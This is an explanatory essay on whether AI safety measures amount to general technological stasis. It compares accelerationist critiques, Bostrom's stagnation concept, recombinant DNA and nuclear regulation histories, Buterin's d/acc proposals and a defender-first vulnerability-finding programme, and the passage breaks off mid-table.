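# Can Targeted AI Risk Reduction Be Separated from General Technological Stasis?

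## The accusation that AI safety means stopping technology

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with catastrophes, such as a terrorist getting real help with a biological weapon from a model, or developers losing control of their model. Proposed remedies range from testing a model before release to a worldwide ban on building more powerful ones. Critics say that AI safety, across this whole range, is opposition to technological progress, whatever its advocates call it. Many of these critics hold some form of accelerationism, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible and that most attempts to slow it do net harm. They fear technological stasis, a lasting halt or near-halt to technological advance in general, not only in one dangerous line of work.

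### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known version of the charge is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. Andreessen argues that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources, or better technology. He concludes that only technology can drive growth forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Anyone who accepts this argument will see a slowdown in technology as a threat to everything else a society wants.

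Near the end, Andreessen writes that the enemy is "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and against life, and lists twelve names it has used. "Existential risk" comes first. Further down are "trust and safety", the industry's term for the teams that deal with fraud and abuse on a website, and "de-growth", a movement for deliberately smaller economies. Andreessen treats these as branches of one campaign, and a few lines later he writes, "Our enemy is stagnation." But their aims differ. Degrowth advocates want less production, while a trust-and-safety team wants a website that people will keep using.

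In a short passage on AI, Andreessen argues that it could find cures and prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". He discusses no particular bill, test or pause, so "any deceleration" covers both a three-week safety check and a permanent ban. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* applied the charge to regulation, while Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) applied it to a pause.

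Even a commentator who took Andreessen's ideas seriously in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) thought he overreached towards the end of the manifesto, where he names his enemies. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus objected to Andreessen treating people who recognize the risks as the enemy. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist too and argues that working on the risks is part of reaching the good outcomes.

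Andreessen's first "patron saint" of techno-optimism is @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI. E/acc first appeared on Twitter in May 2022, and reactions ranged from enthusiasm to bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its founders set out their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They regard a market economy as a kind of intelligence that finds useful things by trying many at once. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to predict, so their rules mostly suppress the variety this search depends on. They also make a thermodynamic argument about following the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that capture more energy.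 They liken their opponents' position to keeping humanity in "a static equilibrium", which they call a recipe for catastrophic failure. Like Andreessen, the investor Joe Lonsdale groups "doomers", who expect AI to end in disaster, with advocates of degrowth. His *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

By 2026 the accusation was appearing alongside other attacks on AI safety. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and some argued that existing liability law could be used instead of new regulation. The posts surged in September, after a former Anthropic employee's resignation thread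 went viral, and the White House joined in. Johnston is a critic of this campaign and picked accounts because they took part in it, so the collection shows what the accusers argue but is poor evidence of how many people agree with them. In 2023 Axios described a debate that often split between people who wanted AI paused or heavily restricted and people who opposed limits on innovation, whereas NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) is a guide to many factions.

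### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

The first item on Andreessen's list, "existential risk", fits badly with the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), which became one of the founding texts of the AI safety movement. He counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers futures in which nobody dies early. In one class of these, which Bostrom calls "crunches", human life continues but humanity never develops beyond roughly its present condition. One of his examples is a world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that stops technological progress and uses surveillance to make revolt impossible. He also warns against blaming technology for the risks it brings, since failing to develop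 a technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster by his definition.

Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gave the idea a plainer name, "permanent stagnation", and listed it beside human extinction as a class of existential catastrophe. It occurs if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. One subclass is "plateauing", where progress flattens out, for instance because a stable global regime blocks it. Bostrom rates stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction because either would destroy most of what the future could have held. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. Cutting the fuel supply until the rocket hovers would keep it up a little longer, but then it would fall. It does better to keep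 enough thrust to leave Earth's gravity.

In a founding theory of AI safety, Bostrom condemns lasting stasis about as strongly as Andreessen does. In 2002 he even wanted superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) to arrive early, because he thought it would help with other dangers. He also proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Andreessen's manifesto is wrong about what this part of the safety movement set out to achieve.

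But the theory condemns only permanent stagnation, and people can suffer a great deal of stasis that isn't permanent. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom writes that a delay of several million years before humanity makes near-best use of its resources is "brief" by the standard that matters, but someone with a fatal disease uses a different standard. Bostrom had recognized this in 2002, when he wrote that if the people now alive have a special claim, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether they have such a claim. This may be the deepest disagreement here, since two people who both think stagnation is terrible can still differ completely about a twenty-year delay.

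Even when the aim is not stasis, the means of reducing a risk can be a problem. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a case in which a laboratory has just developed machines that build objects atom by atom, and destructive versions are much easier to make than defences. He would limit the technology temporarily to allow time to build the defences, monitor it thoroughly, and use force against countries that refused to join. But somebody has to run the monitoring and declare the defences ready. By 2013 Bostrom was warning that global coordination strong enough to watch everyone could bring permanent stagnation under a repressive regime, and that governments could use speculative dangers to excuse oppressive security bureaucracies.

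A measure can therefore produce stasis without anyone wanting it. If an agency's officials are blamed for every accident they allow but not for the cures they delay, they will tend to refuse approval, and each refusal will look reasonable on its own. Similarly, a rule that permits a technology once it passes a safety test is in practice a ban if nobody knows how to build the test. Neither problem will show up in safety advocates' statements of purpose, even if those statements are sincere.

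The main accelerationist arguments, accordingly, don't need an opponent who hates technology:

- Delay costs lives, because people go on dying of things that a more advanced AI would have prevented.
- Temporary controls stay, because they create officials and companies with an interest in keeping them.
- Enforcement needs surveillance, because a government can't stop people from building a forbidden system unless it can see what they are doing with their computers.
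- Rules favour incumbents, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up can't, and Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.
- Rivals will not stop, so a democracy that holds itself back will, in Andreessen's view, lose to autocracies that don't.

Some people make a stronger form of the incumbents argument, claiming that the big AI companies talk up the danger so that the government will shut out everyone else. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes this as the most popular of several such theories and argues against all of them. The weaker form doesn't depend on this claim about motive, because a rule can protect large companies even if the people who wrote it had no contact with them.

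### Six questions to ask of any measure

Each of these arguments can be true of one measure and false of another, so it helps to ask the same six questions about every case, starting with two simple ones from aviation. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. On September 11, 2001, the FAA closed American airspace to civilian flights while hijackings were under way.

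| Question | Grounding the 737 MAX | Closing US airspace |
|---|---|---|
| What does the measure restrict? | Flights by one type of aircraft | Nearly all civilian flight |
| Whom does it cover? | Airlines that fly the type | Every airline and private pilot |
| What triggers it? | Two crashes with similar flight data | Hijackings, with an unknown number still to come |
| How does it end? | Boeing corrects the flight-control software and pilots take new training | Officials judge that flying is safe again, under new security rules |
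| Who decides? | The FAA, after regulators in China and Europe had already acted | The FAA and the Secretary of Transportation |
| What does enforcement cost everyone else? | Some cancelled flights and dearer tickets | Stranded travellers, halted air freight, flights diverted to other countries |

The grounding was a targeted measure in the sense that matters for AI, because it was aimed at a named risk, covered few actors or activities, and had a stated trigger and a way to end. Closing the airspace was about as broad as an aviation measure can be, but airlines were allowed to fly again after two days, while the grounding lasted twenty months. A critic who asked only whether a measure was temporary, or only whether it was narrow, would therefore misjudge one of the two.

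The grounding could end because engineers could meet its condition. If the FAA had instead demanded proof that no airliner of any type would ever crash again, the rule would still have had a stated trigger and a stated way to end, but it would have closed down commercial aviation for good. A measure therefore needs an answer to the fourth question that somebody can carry out.

The comparison makes AI regulation look easier to enforce than it is. Airliners are large, few and registered, and they take off from airports, so enforcing the grounding required almost no new surveillance. An AI model is a set of files. Once its developer has published it, people can copy it and run it on hardware they already own, which makes the sixth question much harder than it was for the 737 MAX.

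### How the questions apply to AI

Most rules about catastrophic AI risk concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model becomes ordinary within a year or two, so lawmakers who want to cover only frontier models need a way to identify them.

One way to target AI rules is to count compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without a break, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and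 because a high threshold leaves out nearly every university and start-up.

But compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so a threshold that covered a handful of companies in one year can cover many ordinary ones a decade later if nobody updates it. This is one way a targeted measure can become a broad one without anyone deciding to broaden it.

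A capability threshold targets the danger directly by triggering extra safeguards once a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. Measuring compute can't show whether a model has such an ability, so someone has to run an evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do and informs decisions about safeguards or release. For instance, testers might give two groups of novices a laboratory planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

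Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If novices with the model do far better than novices without it, the testers know the ability is there. If they do no better, the model may lack the ability, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions. A rule that requires added safeguards when testers find a dangerous ability is therefore much easier to satisfy than one that forbids release until they have shown there is none, even if both rules name the same ability and use the same test.

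## Nuclear power and recombinant DNA: two earlier tests

People who accept that a proposed AI rule is narrow may still object that it won't stay narrow. Critics of regulation compare this tendency to a ratchet, because rules are easier to add than to remove. Officials have a reason to add a rule after an accident, but not to remove it after ten years without another, since the rule may have prevented one. Companies that have already paid to comply have little desire to let new competitors avoid the expense, and compliance staff depend on the rule for their jobs. The people who would gain from repeal often can't lobby for it, because many of them are future customers of companies that don't exist yet.

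From the 1970s on, American safety rules became looser for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and stricter for nuclear power. Biologists first restricted the technique, then relaxed most of the restrictions within a decade. Nuclear regulators, who had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, added many new requirements, and no American utility started building a new reactor for thirty years after 1979.

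### How biologists relaxed their own rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and splice the pieces into small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other spliced DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses into DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The paper also advised caution with animal DNA in general but asked for no limits on other work.

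The moratorium was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. This condition was vague, but the signatories also called for an international conference early the next year, so someone would have to revisit the moratorium soon. Nobody could enforce the request. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

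In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they expected recombinant DNA techniques to revolutionize molecular biology, though the techniques had no practical application yet. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and to rule out a few experiments until better facilities existed.

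The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, explains that the guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of "physical containment" and a level of "biological containment". The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, where researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits. Biological containment meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies could ignore them. Enforcement placed almost no burden on outsiders, because NIH could withhold a grant without monitoring anyone who hadn't asked for one.

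For the next two and a half years the ratchet argument looked right. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. He blames both his agency and the molecular biologists who drafted the rules. The drafters had hardly consulted experts on infection, who thought it improbable that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines. Its advisory committee proposed a complete rewrite in September 1977, but hearings and legal review delayed it until January 1979. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, several cities considered rules, and Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all of the research.

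A separate lawsuit tried to block an experiment that NIH had designed to measure the risk. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin wanted to put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and see whether the bacteria would infect mice. A court let them go ahead in March 1978, and the next year their team reported that mice fed or injected with the live bacteria had not become infected. If the plaintiff had won, biologists would have lost some of the best evidence for loosening the rules, and rules that stay in place until someone shows the danger is small can last indefinitely if nobody is allowed to test it.

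The 1979 revision exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless and reduced containment for others. It also gave NIH a procedure for making further changes, including abolishing the guidelines. NIH used this procedure in January 1980 to lower the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain that researchers used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The 1976 guidelines had also forbidden the release of engineered organisms outdoors. NIH approved a field test on crops in 1983, but a lawsuit and further reviews delayed it until 1987.

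NIH decided in 1982 to keep the guidelines mandatory for the researchers it funds, and they still apply half a century after they were first published. But the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt, along with similar work in yeast and a common soil bacterium, unless the DNA comes from a dangerous pathogen. The rules have therefore lasted, as the ratchet argument predicts, but contrary to that argument they have not grown. Biologists doing routine cloning now have far fewer requirements to meet than in 1976, while those working with lethal viruses still face strict containment.

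### A radiation rule without a stopping point

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, limits radiation doses to 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. For about fifty years, plants have also had to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below these limits, a principle known as ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The same principle covers hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials.

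ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If so, halving even a tiny dose prevents some cancers, on average, and no dose above zero is too low to be worth reducing. The only limit is the word "reasonably", and what is reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford. Suppose a reactor can sell electricity for 6 cents a kilowatt-hour while a coal plant needs 9. The reactor's owner could spend up to 3 cents a kilowatt-hour on additional protection and still compete, so an inspector can call that spending reasonable, even though spending the full 3 cents would eliminate the reactor's price advantage.

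The engineer Jack Devanney, who has worked on a reactor start-up, thinks this is what happened. Fossil fuel prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and he says ALARA let the cost of nuclear power rise in step with the cost of coal. After 1980 coal became cheaper again, but the safety requirements remained, and companies stopped building new plants. If he is right, safety requirements under a rule with no numerical target can use up any saving that engineers make.

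But ALARA governs exposure to radiation, and many of the expensive requirements were meant to prevent accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through hundreds of cables. The Cato Institute, which is usually hostile to regulation, cites the fire as experience that partly justified new standards. The NRC also defined "reasonable" in dollars in at least one area. From 1975 it expected designers to add equipment for cleaning a plant's routine releases as long as the equipment cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed.) This gave designers a stopping point that the ALARA principle itself lacks.

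### What made American reactors expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. It starts with the "overnight" cost of 107 American plants, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest on loans. The cost of a new plant rose by about 115% each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, and for three of the four designs the first plant was the cheapest.

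They then took one design, split its cost into 61 accounts, and calculated how much each account contributed to the total increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. The reactor design itself hadn't changed. Compilers of a federal cost database in 1988 attributed the rise to the growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and low worker morale, among other things. They didn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

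To get numbers for the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. In their model, the cost of the building depends on how much steel and concrete it needs, what those materials cost, what workers earn, and how much material a worker installs per hour. They worked out how far each of these had pushed up the cost between 1976 and 2017 and then assigned each change to a cause:

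- About 30% came from safety procedures and inspectors slowing down work on the site.
- About 30% came from research and redesign.
- Most of the rest came from falling productivity that no rule had directly required, for instance when crews had to wait for tools.

Safety regulation could account for more than 30%, because some of the redesign was also for safety. A new cooling system that works without an operator's help required a much thicker steel shell, and the researchers counted that change as research. Regulation could also have contributed to the poor morale. But the building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so applying the 30% to whole plants would require further evidence. According to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, the researchers concluded that changes in safety rules were "only one of numerous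 factors".

Their productivity figures support both sides. Across the American construction industry, the amount of material workers installed per hour fell by about 14% over the period. In nuclear construction it fell five to six times as fast. It dropped suddenly between 1979 and 1980, just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the NRC was tightening its requirements. Yet interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of management problems such as missing materials and too many crews in the same space.

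If reactors are inherently expensive to make safe, costs should have risen everywhere. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in 2016 using overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all the reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked, reports that they found "no inherent cost escalation trend". The United States was an outlier. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that South Korea's costs, in 2010 dollars, fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, though later, larger reactors cost somewhat more. A single Korean utility owned all the reactors and built the same design repeatedly, changing it only in small steps.

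But this comparison doesn't isolate regulation, because South Korea differed from the United States in many other ways. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) points out that South Korea's figures came from the utility and were not independently audited. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, notes that the number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 within the original 2016 study. In 2012 and 2013, the Korean industry admitted that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipping safety work. MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea’s nuclear industry* (2019) covers the scandals that followed the country's success.

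Both groups of critics also object to overnight costs because they leave out interest, which makes up a large part of a reactor's cost. In the United States, interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost, according to figures that Gilbert and colleagues take from the 2016 study. They make this point against the optimistic view of nuclear power, but it also strengthens the case against unstable regulation. When a new rule forces a utility to rebuild part of an unfinished plant, the utility pays for the work and also pays interest on everything it has already built, while the plant earns nothing.

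Regulation alone can't explain why the industry stalled. According to Koomey and colleagues, utilities made 40% of reactor cancellations before Three Mile Island, when growth in electricity demand was hard to predict. One Florida reactor took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while others under the same federal regulator took far longer. Still, Nordhaus is right to criticize nuclear supporters who deny that regulation had a significant effect. New rules made American reactors considerably more expensive, and utilities then burned more coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

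### Loosening the nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to license reactors faster and reconsider its radiation limits. The agency responded with a series of proposals, including a 553-page overhaul of licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called the overhaul possibly the most consequential in a generation. In July 2026 the NRC was also proposing to drop ALARA. The dose limits would stay the same, but plants would have to take specific protective steps, which would get stricter as workers' potential doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that this was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott). In late August the agency was still preparing to abandon the principle, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*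 (Brumfiel, 2026).

In October the NRC also let companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War had demonstrated. This was the first major change to its reactor rules that it completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Newsroom America also reported that a week later the NRC shortened the hearings in which opponents contest a licence, aiming to settle most cases in about a year. In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and on issues that greatly affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

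So even nuclear rules can be loosened, but it took about fifty years and an order from the president. The reason was also different. NIH relaxed its guidelines as biologists learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The NRC is relaxing its rules while a president wants to quadruple nuclear output, partly to power data centres for AI. The need for electricity isn't evidence about the danger of radiation, though critics may be wrong to worry that doses will now gradually rise towards the limits.

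### When controls loosen

A small experiment with a clear result could change biologists' minds about K-12. Nobody can run a comparable test on very low doses of radiation, because any cancers they cause are too few to detect among the cancers people get anyway, even in a very large study. Critics of ALARA therefore had no decisive result to bring to the NRC.

The NIH guidelines were also easy to relax in parts, because the advisory committee could move one kind of experiment to a lower containment level without deciding whether recombinant DNA in general was safe. And NIH, which made the decision, wanted the research to succeed because it was paying for it, while the NRC gets the blame for a meltdown and no credit for cheap electricity. But an agency that wants the research may be too lenient. NIH's parent department responded to this danger in 1978 by putting more members from outside biology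 on the committee.

Luck may have mattered as much as any of this. The nuclear industry had an accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas nobody is known to have caught a disease from a recombinant organism in those years. If somebody had, NIH could have used the same graded levels and procedure to tighten the guidelines. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the design of the rules and how much from the absence of an accident.

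AI rules based on capability thresholds resemble the NIH guidelines, because they attach stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, which developers can test for. But biologists could build up evidence about K-12 because it was the same strain in 1980 as in 1974. Developers replace a frontier model within months, and a reassuring test of one is weaker evidence about the next. NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants from scientists who had no product to sell. AI companies have their own money and are competing to sell products, so a voluntary moratorium would be much harder to sustain.

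Critics of AI regulation often cite the nuclear case, but people who want to slow AI study it too. *Nuclear power*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looks at the future of AI, treats it as an example of a society holding back a valuable technology. The comparison is weak for a rule that requires a company to publish a safety plan, because revising a document is much easier than rebuilding part of a reactor. It is stronger for a rule that requires permission before training or release. A company waiting for approval keeps paying for its data centre while its chips become outdated, much as a utility keeps paying interest on an unfinished reactor.

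## Defensive acceleration: speeding up protective technology

The NIH guidelines and the nuclear rules both reduced risk by restraining the technology that caused it. Another approach is to speed up protective technology, so that a vaccine is ready before anyone engineers the virus, or programmers fix their software before criminals get a tool that can break into it. People who favour this approach can want faster progress in most fields, so the charge that AI safety means stopping technology is hard to apply to them.

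### From Bostrom to d/acc

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, so he wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrive. His original proposal included slowing some technologies down. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

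Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, and four colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguished between safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less harmful; defensive technologies, which limit its damage from outside; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, these might be a filter in the chimney, an air purifier in a nearby school, and a solar farm. For AI, they might be training a model to refuse dangerous requests, repairing the software it could attack, and using a narrow model that predicts protein shapes but can't write a computer virus.

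The best-known version came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to it. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delay is harmful. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a passage in which he calls the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high". But Buterin thinks that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the right direction on their own.

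Buterin calls his programme d/acc, usually read as "defensive acceleration". The name is a variation on e/acc, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He sorts defensive technologies into four groups:

- **Physical defence** protects people and infrastructure from large-scale attack. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, can keep a town supplied after an enemy cuts the grid.
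- **Biological defence** includes air filters, vaccines, and testing sewage for new viruses.
- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks where everyone agrees who the attacker is, such as someone breaking into a bank account. Encryption and more secure software belong here.
- **Information defence** deals with cases where people disagree about who is misleading whom. One of his examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts and displays a correction only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful.

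Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), imagines how these would work together in a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that can detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out within two months without a mandatory lockdown.

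### Why decentralization is part of the argument

Buterin argues, partly on political grounds, against having a powerful agency build the defences and make everyone use them. When attack is easy, people need a protector, and that protector may end up ruling them permanently. Small free communities can survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

He also thinks the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. His main example is Covid. Governments funded research into making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. If one body controls the defences, its mistakes affect everyone.

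In 2023 Buterin ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year lead. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Majorities chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are likely to dislike central control. Even so, the polls show that people with little hostility to technology will choose a long delay if the alternative frightens them enough.

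Buterin rejects a general slowdown. He argues that delay does enormous harm and that, except in a totalitarian world, whoever secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gets ahead. He accepts that slowing down sometimes works for a while, and cites the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Buterin's two brakes

Buterin's 2023 essay contained no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI. The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety advocates, who said that the defences he proposed might be ready in fifty years but superintelligence might arrive in six. In 2025 he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and there might be only five years left. He worried that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that governments would exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

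His first choice was liability, which lets people sue for the damage that an AI system causes. He would start with users, who decide what the system does, because liability would lead them to prefer tools that stay under their control. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop the system or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggested liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory with an insecure DNA-printing machine would then have a strong reason to secure it.

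Liability slows development only a little, because nobody needs permission to build anything. But it makes some victims of hacking pay for what the hacker did, and a small clinic may not be able to defend itself against a frontier model, however much it stands to lose. Lawsuits also come after the harm. If the damage is a thousand times what a company is worth, the company risks no more than bankruptcy, so it will take too little care.

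Buterin would go further only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. He would then want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. It could work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip into AI hardware built for data centres, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week the hardware needs three digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
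3. The same signatures authorize every machine in the world, so the three bodies can't keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's.
4. If a signature is missing, all of the hardware stops.

Buterin expects ordinary laws to exempt armies, and the third step is meant to prevent this. The weekly connection also makes the scheme too annoying to extend to laptops, which he counts as an advantage. He calls both liability and the hardware pause stopgaps because he expects laptops to match what a supercomputer can do about five years later.

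Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If total capacity grows at the same rate, a 90% cut would return it to its level about two and a half years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about five years earlier. The cut would affect everyone who uses AI in a data centre, including hospitals and businesses that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

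This makes the hardware pause very broad but meant to be brief, like the closing of American airspace in 2001. Its weakness is that nothing in the chip enforces the limit of one to two years. The hardware needs all three signatures to run, so any one of the bodies can stop it alone, and all three must agree before it starts again. A treaty that caps compute could at least include an expiry date, and Buterin's scheme would need something similar to give accelerationists reason to believe that the pause would be temporary.

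### Giving defenders the better model first

Cybersecurity is the best place to check whether defensive acceleration works, because companies have tried it on a large scale and published some of the numbers. Almost all large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an attacker misuse the software. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps both criminals, who can exploit them, and programmers, who can remove them. If programmers get the model first, they can start removing vulnerabilities before criminals can use it to find them.

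In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the access programme, explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. By May these organizations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older model.

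Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Progress was much slower here. By late May the company had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, and others have reported them:

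| Open-source findings by November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 37,966 |
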